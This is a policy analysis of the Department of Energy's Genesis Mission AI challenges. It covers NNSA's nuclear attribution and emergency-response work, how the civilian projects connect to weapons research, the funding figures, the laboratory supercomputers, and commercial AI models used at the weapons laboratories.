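Blaming the right country matters for deterrence as well as for justice. Suppose a country that helps terrorists has a probability p of being blamed for an attack, and a country that doesn't help has a probability q of being wrongly blamed for one. The threat of punishment discourages help only to the extent that p is larger than q. If faster analysis raised p from 0.70 to 0.80 but also raised q from 0.05 to 0.25, the difference would fall from 0.65 to 0.55. Countries would then have less reason to refuse to help terrorists, even though more of the guilty ones would face punishment.

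A confident wrong answer would be most dangerous in the first days after an attack. Much of the public would want revenge, and a president whose report named a country with 95% confidence would find it hard to wait before retaliating. Even if the 95% figure was accurate, one in 20 such reports would name the wrong country, and that country might have nuclear weapons.

Retaliation can wait, but speed is valuable for other reasons. Knowing what kind of bomb exploded could help responders judge whether there might be another, and knowing what the fallout contains would help doctors. NNSA could release quick results for public safety and require slower, independent confirmation before anyone used them to assign blame. The department doesn't make this distinction in either list, where it promises to speed up "policy and response decisions" along with everything else.

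### The oracle problem and the promised safeguards

Herbert Lin's warning in Scientific American that AI is not an oracle applies more directly to these three challenges than to any of the others. Engineers can check an AI-designed part by testing it until it breaks, but an official who doubts that a country made a bomb has no similar test and may have to decide before other evidence arrives.

In February the department promised several safeguards against misplaced trust, but it dropped many of them when it rewrote the entries in July.

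| Subject | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: whom to watch | "Rogue and dangerous actors" | "Our adversaries," meaning their nuclear weapons programs |
| Proliferation: checks | Confidence scores, continuous testing and red-teaming | Confidence scores, and validation for new types of data |
| Emergency response: checks | Red-teaming and "auditable human-approval workflows" | "Auditable AI," with no mention of red-teaming or human approval |
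| Emergency response: new tools | Computing in the field | Drones, robots, threat maps and risk scores for nuclear sites |
| Attribution: certainty | Origin can be "positively determined" | Origin "can be determined" |
| Attribution: subject | Nuclear and radiological material, including dirty bombs | Nuclear material and the design of exploded devices |
| Attribution: checks | Signature libraries, calibration, uncertainty estimates, chain of custody and expert oversight | None of these |

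Red-teaming means having people try to fool or break a system before an enemy does. Chain of custody is the record of everyone who has handled a sample, which investigators need to show that nobody contaminated or switched it. Both are standard practice, and NNSA may intend to follow them whatever is on the list. But outsiders can hold the department only to what it has published, which is now very little for attribution.

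The February safeguards would have dealt with part of Lin's worry. Uncertainty estimates help if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Checking this takes many cases with known answers. No terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear bomb, so nobody can check a model's calibration on such attacks, the case that matters most.

Exercises are the best substitute. Nuclear forensics laboratories in different countries already practice by analyzing the same unlabeled samples, and NNSA could enter its AI in these exercises. Some samples should come from sources outside the model's library, and others from a laboratory with a different microscope. A model that correctly flagged samples it couldn't identify would deserve more trust than one with a slightly higher score.

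Experts overseeing the AI need independent evidence here, as they do in weapon design. A second team could analyze the sample without knowing what the AI found.

### Are these nuclear weapons problems?

All three challenges belong to NNSA and mention deterrence, which is why they are among the eight, but attribution has the strongest connection to weapons. In July the department wrote that the work draws on NNSA's history of designing nuclear weapons, and the aim is to support a threat of retaliation. The proliferation challenge is about other countries' weapons, and this has been clearer since July. In February it also covered stopping nuclear material and information from reaching criminals and terrorists, and prosecuting those responsible.

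Emergency response has the weakest connection to nuclear weapons and is mostly a public safety program. NEST would be just as useful after an accident with a hospital's radiation source, and the department hopes that civilian emergency services and foreign partners will use the same tools. The department also claims that the system would strengthen deterrence but doesn't explain how. A quick response might make an attack less harmful and so less tempting.

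The United States would need to detect, trace and respond to nuclear threats even if it had no nuclear weapons. Canada and Japan have none, and both have needed help with nuclear emergencies. The objection that AI could help build more warheads hardly applies to these three challenges. But they are more relevant than the five about the American stockpile to the worry that AI could influence a decision to use warheads.

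## The eighteen civilian challenges and their military uses

The other 18 challenges on the February list are civilian, but the Department of Energy plans to work on many of them with laboratories and supercomputers that NNSA also uses for warheads. The challenges' value to the weapons program varies widely, even between projects in the same challenge. For example, AI that designs laser fusion experiments could help weapons scientists directly, while AI for a magnetic fusion reactor would help them much less.

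### What the department wants from civilian AI

Eight of the challenges concern energy and infrastructure. Nuclear power has the most ambitious numerical targets. The Department of Energy wants AI to help companies design, license, build and run reactors at least twice as fast, and to cut operating costs by more than 50%. Idaho National Laboratory's Prometheus project has much the same goals. *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the department selected the project for $60 million over three years, the largest investment among those it chose in July. Sandia is one of the 32 partners.

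Halving the schedule would probably save more than halving operating costs, because construction accounts for most of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. Suppose a one-gigawatt reactor costs $10 billion before interest, the builder spends the money evenly, and lenders charge 7% a year. By the time the reactor opens, the bill will be about $14.3 billion if construction takes ten years and about $11.9 billion if it takes five. The $2.4 billion difference fits the department's promise of "multi-billion-dollar cost savings per gigawatt." But AI would have to speed up construction itself to achieve this, because faster paperwork does little for a builder who is waiting for welders or a large forging.

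The grid challenge also has numerical targets for speed, cost and reliability. For fusion, the department wants computer models of entire power plants. The cleanup challenge is tied to the department's environmental office's plans for 2040. The other four energy and infrastructure challenges, which have no numerical targets, cover cheaper buildings, data centers that strain the grid less, forecasts of water supply weeks to years ahead, and better ways to extract oil, gas and underground heat.

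Three challenges are about manufacturing and minerals. AI would help factories turn laboratory discoveries into products, speed up production of biofuels and biological chemicals "by orders of magnitude," and connect data on mineral deposits with data on refining and costs. It would also look for substitutes for scarce minerals.

The three challenges on quantum and computing have no numerical targets. The department wants AI to correct errors in quantum computers, discover new quantum algorithms, and design computer chips together with their materials and manufacturing methods.

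The last four challenges are in basic science. The department hopes to bring new materials to market in months to a few years, rather than "many years" to decades. It also wants robotic laboratories, particle accelerators that need less manual tuning, and AI that combines results from hundreds of physics experiments. Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission Projects* describes a project in which AI agents would propose materials and test them in a robotic laboratory, which could speed up discovery 100-fold.

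The reactor and grid targets are easier to check than promises of "orders of magnitude" or "100-fold," because companies already record construction times, costs and power cuts.

### How the civilian challenges connect to weapons

The table sorts the 18 civilian challenges by their main connection to nuclear weapons. Some have more than one connection, and a few could reasonably go in a different row.

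| Main connection | Challenges | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the weapons program's legacy | Nuclear cleanup | 1 |
| Sharing facilities or methods with weapons research | Fusion, accelerators, materials design, autonomous laboratories, fundamental physics | 5 |
| Supplying industries that defense also needs | Manufacturing, critical minerals, microelectronics, nuclear energy, quantum systems | 5 |
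| Weak | Buildings, biotechnology, data centers, quantum algorithms, water, the grid, underground energy | 7 |

### Waste from old warheads

During the Cold War, plants at Hanford and Savannah River dissolved spent reactor fuel in acid, extracted plutonium for warheads and pumped the leftover liquid into underground tanks. Around 90 million gallons of tank waste still need treatment. The department estimates its total cleanup liability at $540 billion.

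Much of the difficulty is in scaling up, because a treatment that works in a beaker may clog pipes or foam too much in a full-size plant. The department wants to train a foundation model on more than 30 years of data from its waste plants so that engineers can predict such problems before they build or change anything. Decades of records from Savannah River's plants could help with the newer one at Hanford. However, the two sites' wastes differ chemically, so a model that is accurate at Savannah River could be wrong at Hanford.

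Two projects in the Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) fit this plan. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads WASTECHAT, which the lab describes as a first step toward a foundation model for the cleanup office. Savannah River National Laboratory leads SCOPE, which would predict the chemistry of salt waste to help plan its treatment.

The weapons program created this cleanup problem, but solving it wouldn't improve warheads. The department hopes to reuse some of the recovered material for energy and medicine and doesn't mention weapons. Cleanup could still help NNSA indirectly at Savannah River, where the cleanup and weapons programs share a site. People who live nearby might object less to a new pit plant if the old tanks were empty.

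### Neutrons from fusion

Fusion research shares a major facility with weapons research, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore. Its fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules of energy, so the number of neutrons from a shot is roughly

N = E / (2.8 × 10⁻¹²)

where E is the energy released by fusion, in joules. The successful shot of December 2022 released about 3 million joules and therefore about 10¹⁸ neutrons.

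A power company would use that energy to make electricity, but weapons scientists also have a use for the neutrons. Pleasanton Weekly's *What's cooking at the Livermore Lab* (2025) reports that Livermore exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to them to study whether American warheads could survive an enemy's missile defenses. A defender could damage an approaching warhead with neutrons from a nuclear explosion, even without hitting it. If AI found a capsule design that released twice as much energy, the capsule would also release twice as many neutrons, and Livermore could test plutonium under harsher conditions.

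Some Genesis projects could contribute to this. Livermore leads one to 3D-print more precise fusion targets. The Laboratory for Laser Energetics' *LLE selected for DOE Genesis Mission award to advance AI-driven fusion research* describes another, in which a University of Rochester team will develop AI to design implosions and help run the experiments. NNSA is already the Rochester laboratory's main funder.

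Other fusion projects have much less to offer weapons scientists. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists one led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which will build a digital twin of its experimental reactor, SPARC. The reactor uses magnets to confine a hot gas far thinner than the fuel in an exploding warhead, so a good model of it would reveal little about implosions. The company's experience with tritium could still be useful to NNSA.

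Particle accelerators are a similar case. Scoles noted in Scientific American that they can help reveal how particles inside a weapon behave, and the DARHT machine at Los Alamos uses two of them to x-ray mock warhead parts. In October the department chose Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to lead work on shared AI software for designing and running accelerators at several national laboratories. Los Alamos might be able to use some of it at DARHT. But DARHT runs only a few experiments a year, so it can't give software the constant feedback that research accelerators provide, often for weeks at a time.

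### Chips that survive radiation

Defense also needs microelectronics, for example. A warhead's electronics have to keep working if another nuclear weapon explodes nearby. Ordinary chips may fail because radiation releases electric charge inside them, which can change stored data or cause damaging currents. Sandia makes radiation-resistant chips for warheads in its own plant, partly because commercial manufacturers have little interest in such small orders.

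AXESS, one of the October awards, is led by Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. The team will use AI to design chips for space, extreme cold and high radiation. Fermilab needs them for particle detectors, but a tool that designs radiation-resistant chips quickly could also interest Sandia.

The chips themselves might be less useful, because a detector and a warhead receive radiation at very different rates. A dose delivered in a ten-millionth of a second has a rate about 3 × 10¹⁵ times higher than the same dose spread over ten years. A design that survives slow damage can still fail in a sudden burst. Sandia would have to change the requirements, run new simulations and test the resulting chips, so NNSA would gain a faster way to design a chip rather than a finished part.

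The link through minerals is less specific. Livermore has worked with other laboratories on a new way to make magnets from neodymium, a rare earth metal whose supply China largely controls. Electric cars, wind turbines and the small motors that steer missiles all use neodymium magnets. A secure American supply would help the makers of all three and leave the armed forces less vulnerable to a Chinese export ban, but it wouldn't help design warheads.

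The government also produces tritium for warheads by irradiating special rods in commercial reactors in Tennessee. But those reactors are already operating, and NNSA doesn't need the whole industry to build new ones twice as fast.

### Where the link is weak

The challenges on buildings and water prediction have little to do with weapons. NNSA badly needs new buildings, but software that speeds up housing permits or corrects a faulty thermostat won't supply Los Alamos with gloveboxes. Water forecasts might help a weapons plant plan for a drought, as they would help any factory or farm.

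The grid and data center challenges have almost as little to do with weapons, although the laboratories' supercomputers need a lot of electricity. Biotechnology could have serious military uses, but they would be biological rather than nuclear.

In July, the White House named the Department of War as a partner in the quantum systems challenge and in two biology challenges that extend the February one. The quantum work includes sensors for positioning, navigation and timing. Submarines, including those that carry nuclear missiles, could use these sensors to navigate without satellite signals. This links the challenge to nuclear forces more closely than its title, "Realizing Quantum Systems for Discovery", suggests, though the link is to the submarines rather than the warheads.

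### Testing the dual-use argument

Bahrad Sokhansanj, the former Livermore researcher, argued that much of the civilian list is dual use, and gave accelerators and advanced factories as examples. Scoles adds that the United States wants to depend less on other countries for minerals and manufactured goods, and that scientific leadership has given it influence abroad since the Second World War.

Sokhansanj is right about a lot of this science, but almost everything is dual use. Soldiers live in buildings, drink water and use electricity, so a definition that includes any possible military benefit would cover all 18 civilian challenges and be useless for distinguishing weapons work from science.

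The same reasoning applies to a weapons challenge with civilian uses. In the February list, the department wrote that automakers and shipbuilders could use technology from its challenge on weapon design and production, but few people would call that challenge a civilian program as a result.

A narrower test is what the weapons program would lose if a civilian project ended. If the Rochester project ended, weapons scientists could lose software that improves their own implosion experiments. Sandia might have to develop more of its own design tools without AXESS, while NNSA would lose almost nothing without better water forecasts. Outsiders can't apply this test perfectly because they don't know everything NNSA is working on, but they can still use it to distinguish between projects.

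Classifying the challenges was secondary for Sokhansanj, who mainly wanted Genesis to pay for countermeasures and cybersecurity because he worried that hackers could steal dangerous results.

This proposal doesn't depend on the broad definition. How much protection a result needs depends on how much harm someone could do with it and how easily they could use it, whether or not the Pentagon is interested. Biology is a strong example. Yale won a Genesis award for AI that designs genomes. The project's title doesn't suggest a harmful purpose, but reviewers should consider possible misuse much more carefully for a reliable genome designer than for software that tunes an accelerator.

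There is also a case for spending more of the security money on civilian projects than on warheads, because weapons research already has guards, clearances and classified networks, while university biologists normally publish their methods. Review before publication could prevent some harm, but it would also slow useful research, so it makes sense only for the most dangerous subjects.

Genesis already pays for some security research. The July awards include at least four projects on protecting AI from attack:

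- the University of Arizona will study how to make scientific AI harder to fool;
- Old Dominion University will develop checks that use physics to protect AI-run research;
- North Carolina State University will develop agents that defend other AI agents;
- the University of Arkansas will work on AI models for power grids.

Judging by their titles, these projects are about stopping an attacker from corrupting an AI system or its results. Sokhansanj was more worried about theft, which requires different defenses, such as limits on who can copy a model or dataset.

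The July list comes closer to what he wanted on countermeasures. It adds a challenge on detecting biological threats and tracing their source, which the White House says will "accelerate countermeasure design." Neither that goal nor the July challenge on software security guarantees that each risky project will get its own protection.

### Civilian projects at the weapons laboratories

On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects from its open competition for mostly civilian research. Livermore leads ten, Los Alamos seven and Sandia six, for a total of 23, or 8%. The three laboratories are also partners in many projects led by others. The selected teams still had to negotiate their awards before receiving any money, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

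Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near Livermore, argues that even basic science and energy projects "may strengthen the same personnel, facilities, models, and computing infrastructure" that the weapons program uses. The titles and short descriptions of the 23 projects allow a rough check of this claim. Livermore's descriptions appear in DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore Lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026), and Sandia's in Sandia Lab News' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* (2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory published only titles.

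| Apparent link to weapons work | Livermore | Los Alamos | Sandia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close: similar experiments or equipment | Fusion targets; laser diagnostics; laser-driven accelerators | None | None | 3 |
| Possible: methods that weapons scientists could reuse | Defects in materials; supercomputer performance | Nuclear fuel qualification; AI that writes scientific code; AI for joint design of systems; wear in fusion materials | AI for choosing experiments and comparing models; simulation of complex flows; surfaces of fusion materials | 9 |
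| Weak | Particle physics; atmosphere and clouds; cosmology; proteins; quantum circuits | Cracks in the earth's crust; underground energy; oceans, ice and water | Mineral mapping; clouds; underground chemistry and water | 11 |

By this count, 12 of the 23 projects have a close or possible link to weapons work. The three with close links are all at Livermore and involve lasers or their targets.

Two of the possible links are easy to trace. Los Alamos will develop an autonomous system for qualifying nuclear fuel. Engineers must combine simulations with experiments to show that a power-reactor fuel or a warhead material will perform safely for years, so software that plans the fuel experiments might also work for a warhead alloy. Sandia's Agent Bayes would help scientists design experiments and test theories against evidence, and NNSA has the same problem when choosing its next hydrotest.

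Some of the weak links to military uses are debatable. Cracks in rock affect how shock waves travel, so the Los Alamos project on the earth's crust might help analysts recognize a foreign underground nuclear test, though that would be a use in detecting threats rather than building warheads. Titles are also limited evidence, since they may not reveal whether a project's methods are useful or whether it will succeed.

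### How much the weapons program gains

The four things Tri-Valley CAREs mentions aren't equally well supported. Its claim about facilities is strong for the laser projects at Livermore but weak for most of the other projects. Better models of clouds or proteins won't improve a weapon simulation, but general tools for writing code or estimating uncertainty could.

The claim about computing is true in a very broad sense. All winning teams get access to the Genesis platform, including its AI agents and supercomputers. When a university biologist reports a fault in the software, the department can fix it in the classified version too. But this is true of all 278 projects, so the claim has the same weakness as the broad definition of dual use.

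Personnel may be the most important connection, and it could apply to all 23 projects. A physicist might join Livermore to study the expansion of the universe and later move to weapon simulations, which require similar skills in statistics and computing. Interesting civilian research helps the laboratories recruit people who wouldn't apply for a weapons job. In the short term, though, cosmology takes up time that a scientist could spend on warheads. None of the laboratories has said how many people it expects to move between civilian and weapons work.

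The laboratories' statements partly support the group. Los Alamos said its seven projects would advance national security, although none of their titles mentions it. Sandia's Genesis program manager, Jen Gaudioso, spoke of building better research methods for both national security and energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's (2026) description of its materials expertise lists both a center for partnerships with industry and one that develops polymer parts for modernized warheads.

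The group also argues, less convincingly, that most of Livermore's AI work must be related to weapons because about 89% of the lab's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. That may be true of the lab as a whole, but it is little evidence about ten projects from a mostly civilian competition, half of which have only a weak link to weapons. With so much of the requested budget going to weapons, losing the ten projects would probably have little effect on the weapons program.

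NNSA's spending may help civilian science more than these awards help NNSA. NNSA paid for the National Ignition Facility to support stockpile stewardship, and companies that want to build laser fusion power plants now rely on what scientists learned there.

Tri-Valley CAREs wants the department and Livermore to disclose each project's connections to classified or weapons programs before the work begins. The request is reasonable, but scientists often don't know in advance who will reuse their software. The department could also publish a yearly list of the tools NNSA has adopted from civilian projects, without saying how it uses them.

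## Money, computers and commercial AI models

The Department of Energy holds an open competition for most of the civilian challenges on its list, while NNSA chooses the projects for its eight challenges. The clearest new funding for NNSA's challenges is $115 million that Congress approved in 2025, before Genesis existed. That is a small amount compared with NNSA's regular weapons budget, which also pays for its supercomputers.

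### The open competition

The Department of Energy opened the competition on 17 March 2026 with $293.76 million to award. Its call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), came from six offices, which did not include NNSA: Science; Nuclear Energy; Electricity; Environmental Management; Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation; and Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy.

The call has 21 topics. The first 17 match 17 of the 18 civilian challenges, leaving out only the one on buildings. The other four topics are problems that many fields share: writing code for supercomputers, scientific reasoning, protecting AI from attack, and predicting how fluids flow. None of the eight NNSA challenges is among the topics, so nobody could apply for this money to work on them. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls the first 17 topics "a subset" of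 the challenges.

Some of the civilian topics are still close to NNSA's problems.

| NNSA challenge | Similar work open to applicants |
|---|---|
| Safety reviews at weapons plants | AI that drafts safety and licensing documents for power reactors |
| Archive of weapon test records | AI that speeds up the review and release of old documents to the nuclear industry |
| Materials for warheads | AI that shortens the qualification of reactor materials |
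| Experiments at NNSA facilities | Robots and software for autonomous laboratories |

A team could use civilian money to develop a method that NNSA later adopts. The department expects winners to put their data and models on the Genesis platform when practical, and NNSA pays for some of the teams building that platform.

The weapons laboratories could apply, as could production sites such as Pantex, which the rules count as national laboratories. But they had to propose work on one of the 21 topics. The rules would also be poorly suited to warhead research, because a project leader doesn't have to be a US citizen and foreign institutions can join a team.

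Most awards are small. In the first phase, a team gets between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months to show whether AI improves a particular kind of research. After six months, the Department of Energy decides whether the team can compete for the second phase, which lasts three years and is usually worth $6 million to $15 million. The department says only a small fraction will advance and the other projects will end.

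### The awards

The Department of Energy announced 278 selections on 22 July in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. Although companies lead few of the projects, 157 are taking part. The department said no funding opportunity in its history had drawn a larger response.

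The $60 million award for the Prometheus nuclear energy project was the first from the second phase, according to Penn State, one of the partners. The amount is four times the usual maximum.

On 8 October the Department of Energy added 12 second-phase projects worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six first-phase projects. It gave a first-year total of 297 projects, although the two announcements add up to 296. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported that the department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers that day.

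The awards add up to more than the $293.76 million in the call. The 13 second-phase projects total $219 million. If the other 283 are all first-phase projects of the usual size, they will cost another $142 million to $212 million.

The figures fit if the call's budget covers only the first year of the long projects. If their costs are spread evenly, that year would cost $73 million, and all the projects together would need between $215 million and $285 million from this budget. The other $146 million would have to come from later budgets, which Congress hasn't promised.

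### NNSA's $115 million

Congress approved NNSA's AI money in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. According to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, NNSA has until 30 September 2029 to spend it. That averages about $27 million a year.

The same law provided $150 million for civilian AI research at the department. NNSA therefore received 43% of the combined AI money, while its share of the challenges on the February list was 31%. This difference is weak evidence about priorities within Genesis, because Congress divided the money seven months before the department published the list.

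The law says only that NNSA's $115 million is for accelerating "nuclear national security missions" with AI. It doesn't divide the money among projects, so outsiders can't tell from it how much NNSA will spend on checking drawings, designing warheads or tracing smuggled uranium. Much of the work is also classified, whereas anyone can count the winning projects for the civilian challenges and see who leads them.

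Congress later restricted how NNSA can use its AI budget. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, money for developing AI or buying the computers to run it "may only be used to support the nuclear security missions" of the agency, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. NNSA couldn't use the money to forecast river flows, for example.

Other agencies can still set up their own national security AI programs. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* explains that such a program can use NNSA's resources if it pays the full cost and doesn't interfere with the nuclear work. The restriction applies to NNSA's money, so it doesn't prevent NNSA from using software that a civilian office paid for. NNSA can therefore use civilian offices' ideas and tools more easily than those offices can use NNSA's money.

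### How much of the money is new

IFP, the think tank that sorted the challenges by type, reports that most of the money for Genesis comes from the department's regular annual budget or from funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. That includes much of the $320 million the department has awarded for building the platform. Calling an existing project part of Genesis can give it new partners or a higher priority but doesn't increase its budget.

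| Money | Amount | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI in the 2025 law | $150 million | Yes, but Congress approved it before Genesis |
| NNSA's AI money in the 2025 law | $115 million | Yes, but Congress approved it before Genesis |
| Awards for the platform | $320 million | Mostly from existing budgets |
| Open competition | $293.76 million | From budgets for 2026 and earlier years |
| Proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | $1.2 billion | Only if Congress agrees |

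These amounts shouldn't be added together. The department cites the civilian AI section of the 2025 law as part of its legal authority for the competition, so some of the same money may appear in two rows. The White House's July figure of more than $5 billion should also be read with caution, because it covers commitments by many agencies, and a commitment can include money that an agency already had.

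The $115 million for AI is small compared with NNSA's ordinary budget. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27.4 billion to maintain, modernize and produce warheads, up from $20.4 billion in 2026. The AI money equals about 0.4% of that request. It was 3% of the $3.9 billion that NNSA received in the 2025 law. Most of that $3.9 billion was for buildings, production and a new warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile.

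The size of the increase in nuclear security funding depends on how officials count it. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows NNSA's total budget rising by $7.4 billion, to $32.8 billion. The president's budget shows an increase of $3.6 billion for nuclear security. The difference is close to the amount NNSA received in the 2025 law, and the department leaves that money out of its starting figure.

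None of the six research programs in the weapons request has AI in its name. The closest is Advanced Simulation and Computing, which pays for weapon simulation codes and the supercomputers that run them. It is much older than Genesis, and its budget at Livermore has been falling. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) gives $297 million for 2025, $238 million for 2026 and a request of $233 million for 2027. The budget may have fallen because Livermore has finished installing its newest large machine. If officials described all of this spending as AI, it would look like a major new investment, even though the 2027 request is 22% below the 2025 figure.

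AI spending is growing more slowly in at least some civilian programs. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $90 million for AI in the Office of Science's computing program in 2025, $117 million in 2026 and a request of $119 million for 2027. The AI request for the office's basic energy research is slightly lower than the 2026 amount.

### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

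In his 2027 budget, Trump asked for $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office, which would support Genesis and build supercomputers. He didn't ask for money specifically for Genesis. The budget describes seven AI machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge, both civilian laboratories.

At the same time, he proposed cutting $1.1 billion from the Office of Science, which has paid for much of Genesis. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* still calls Genesis a primary focus of its AI work. The cut is nearly as large as the new office's budget, but that alone doesn't show that the administration meant to move money from one office to the other. If Congress accepted the cut and rejected the new office, Genesis could end up with less research money than before.

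The House committee that writes the department's spending bill left the new office out of it. As of early July, the full House hadn't debated the bill and the Senate was still considering the request, according to IFP.

The House Armed Services Committee was more generous to NNSA. It approved a bill that would authorize $32.80 billion for the agency, almost exactly what NNSA requested, according to the Congressional Research Service. But authorization only permits a program, and NNSA can't spend the money until Congress also passes a spending bill.

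In November 2026, a year after Trump launched the program, Darío Gil was still telling reporters that Genesis needed more funding.

### The weapons laboratories' supercomputers

NNSA already has some of the most powerful computers in the world, and it is planning more.

| Machine | Laboratory | Status | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Running since 2024 | Classified weapon simulations for all three weapons laboratories |
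| Venado | Los Alamos | Running since 2024; moved to a classified network in 2025 | AI and simulation |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Planned for 2027 | Classified simulation and AI |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Planned | Unclassified science and AI |

El Capitan was the world's fastest supercomputer when it launched, at about 1.7 quintillion calculations a second. It cost around $600 million, so NNSA's $115 million for AI would pay for less than a fifth of it. IFP wrote that China had taken the lead in conventional supercomputing by July 2026.

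Weapon simulations usually need very precise arithmetic, because small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. Most AI models work well with less precise numbers, which a chip can process much faster. The newer machines have chips that can do both kinds of arithmetic.

The two kinds of work also compete for computer time. Suppose a physicist needs 10,000 simulations to train a surrogate model, and each takes 1,000 hours on one of the roughly 11,000 nodes, or separate computers, that make up El Capitan. Running them all would occupy the whole machine for about 38 days. The surrogate might save far more time later, but laboratories would have to delay other work, perhaps including simulations for the yearly assessment of the stockpile.

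Vision does only unclassified work, but it is still useful to the weapons program. Los Alamos can test a method on Vision with university partners, then copy it to Mission, a classified machine, and train it on weapons data. Mission is isolated from ordinary networks, and the result has to stay there unless officials decide that it contains no secrets.

IFP questions whether the department should compete with industry in AI computing, since companies have invested more than $100 billion in new data centers. It suggests the government might do better to coordinate and reduce risks for others. That argument is weaker for weapons work, because NNSA can't send classified data to an ordinary commercial data center.

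### Commercial models on laboratory systems

OpenAI has the best-known agreement with the weapons laboratories. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of its reasoning models, with help from Microsoft, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Because the model runs on the laboratory's own computer, scientists can ask about classified work without sending their questions to OpenAI. The company said its work on nuclear security would include a careful review of possible uses and advice from employees with security clearances.

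In July 2025, Livermore made a business version of Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 employees. Many more people can use it than could use a model on Venado, but for less sensitive work, such as editing a paper or writing ordinary code. They can't use it to discuss warhead design.

Anthropic has also worked with NNSA to stop members of the public from using Claude to learn how to build nuclear weapons. They developed software to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones, such as a student's homework about reactors. In early tests it was right 96% of the time. A weapons laboratory needs a model that answers many of the questions this software is meant to block, since its scientists have legitimate reasons to ask them.

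At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, have signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy for Genesis, according to IFP. The department has also set up a consortium whose members offer computing power, technical expertise or free use of their AI models, and the winners of the July awards get access to some of these models. A memorandum mostly records an intention to cooperate, and doesn't mean that a company's model runs at a weapons laboratory or that NNSA has approved it for classified work.

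IFP supports these partnerships but warns that the department could give companies money, data and scientific advice without getting enough in return. Weapons data would be especially valuable to a company that wanted to make its models better at physics, but the government has the most reason to keep that data secret. Running a copy of the model inside the laboratory avoids most of this problem, as long as nobody sends the conversations or a retrained version back to the company.

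Laboratories that all use the same commercial model could miss the same errors when they check each other's work, as with a shared surrogate model. The company that trained the model also knows far more about its training than customers do. NNSA could reduce its dependence on one company by keeping at least two models from different companies and testing both on problems whose answers it already knows.

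### Buying AI faster

NNSA began looking for more AI suppliers a week after Trump launched Genesis by executive order. It asked companies how their technology could help with its most important operations, as Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security* reports. A request like this lets an agency learn what is available without offering to buy anything.

Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, has good reason to want the agency to buy AI faster. Companies replace their best models several times a year, while federal officials start planning a budget more than a year before they can spend it. If a company releases a new model every three months and NNSA takes nine months to approve one, its scientists will always be about three versions behind.

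Some of this delay has a purpose. A new model may write better code but be worse at indicating when its answers are uncertain, so NNSA can't assume that its tests of the old version still apply. Approving a model for editing reports could reasonably take days. One that runs weapon simulations needs more careful testing, and one that helps certify a warhead needs the most.

Better contracts would help with the paperwork but not the testing. In the open competition, the department uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules and let it pay when a team reaches a milestone. To speed up testing, NNSA could keep a standard set of classified test problems and run every new model on them automatically. The secret-level cloud system it authorized in 2026 might make this easier, because staff wouldn't have to install each model separately at every site.

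### Are 26 goals too many?

IFP thinks the department has given Genesis too many goals. It points out that the Manhattan Project, to which Trump compared the program, had one goal, not 26. It argues that such a long and varied list makes the program hard to explain to Congress and the public, and leaves each challenge with less money and attention.

IFP also sees a conflict between the challenges and the platform. A tool for cleaning up nuclear waste needs data and experts from a few sites, while a platform for all scientists has to work for people with very different needs. IFP wants the department to decide which matters more, choose a handful of priorities and set targets that people can check. It praises the reactor challenge for its numerical targets. For national security work, it suggests officials could report specific results to Congress in classified briefings.

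This would be a good way to supervise NNSA's challenges, since some of the most important results will be secret. A few of the challenges already have numerical targets, such as the one for safety paperwork, but Congress would need to know how long the work takes now. It could also ask how many AI-designed parts failed their tests and how often reviewers rejected the software's advice.

A shorter list might be more military, however. IFP thinks the government should concentrate on work where it has a particular advantage, such as classified research, basic science and national problems like the electricity grid. Private companies can't test plutonium, for example, though they can develop better batteries. If the department kept all eight NNSA challenges from the February list and cut the civilian ones from 18 to seven, NNSA's share would rise from 31% to 53%.

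Cutting the list would also be politically difficult, because a broad program is easier to defend in Congress, even if it is harder to measure. IFP expects members of Congress to object if laboratories in their states lose out, and the department advertised that applications for the July awards came from all 50 states.

The department instead published a longer list later in July, with 33 challenges rather than 26. There is a reasonable argument for starting with many ideas, because nobody knows which uses of AI will work best, and nine months of funding is a cheap way to find out. The department can then give more money to the few projects with good results. This narrows only the civilian work, because NNSA's challenges are outside the competition and the department can't use its results to decide which of them to keep.
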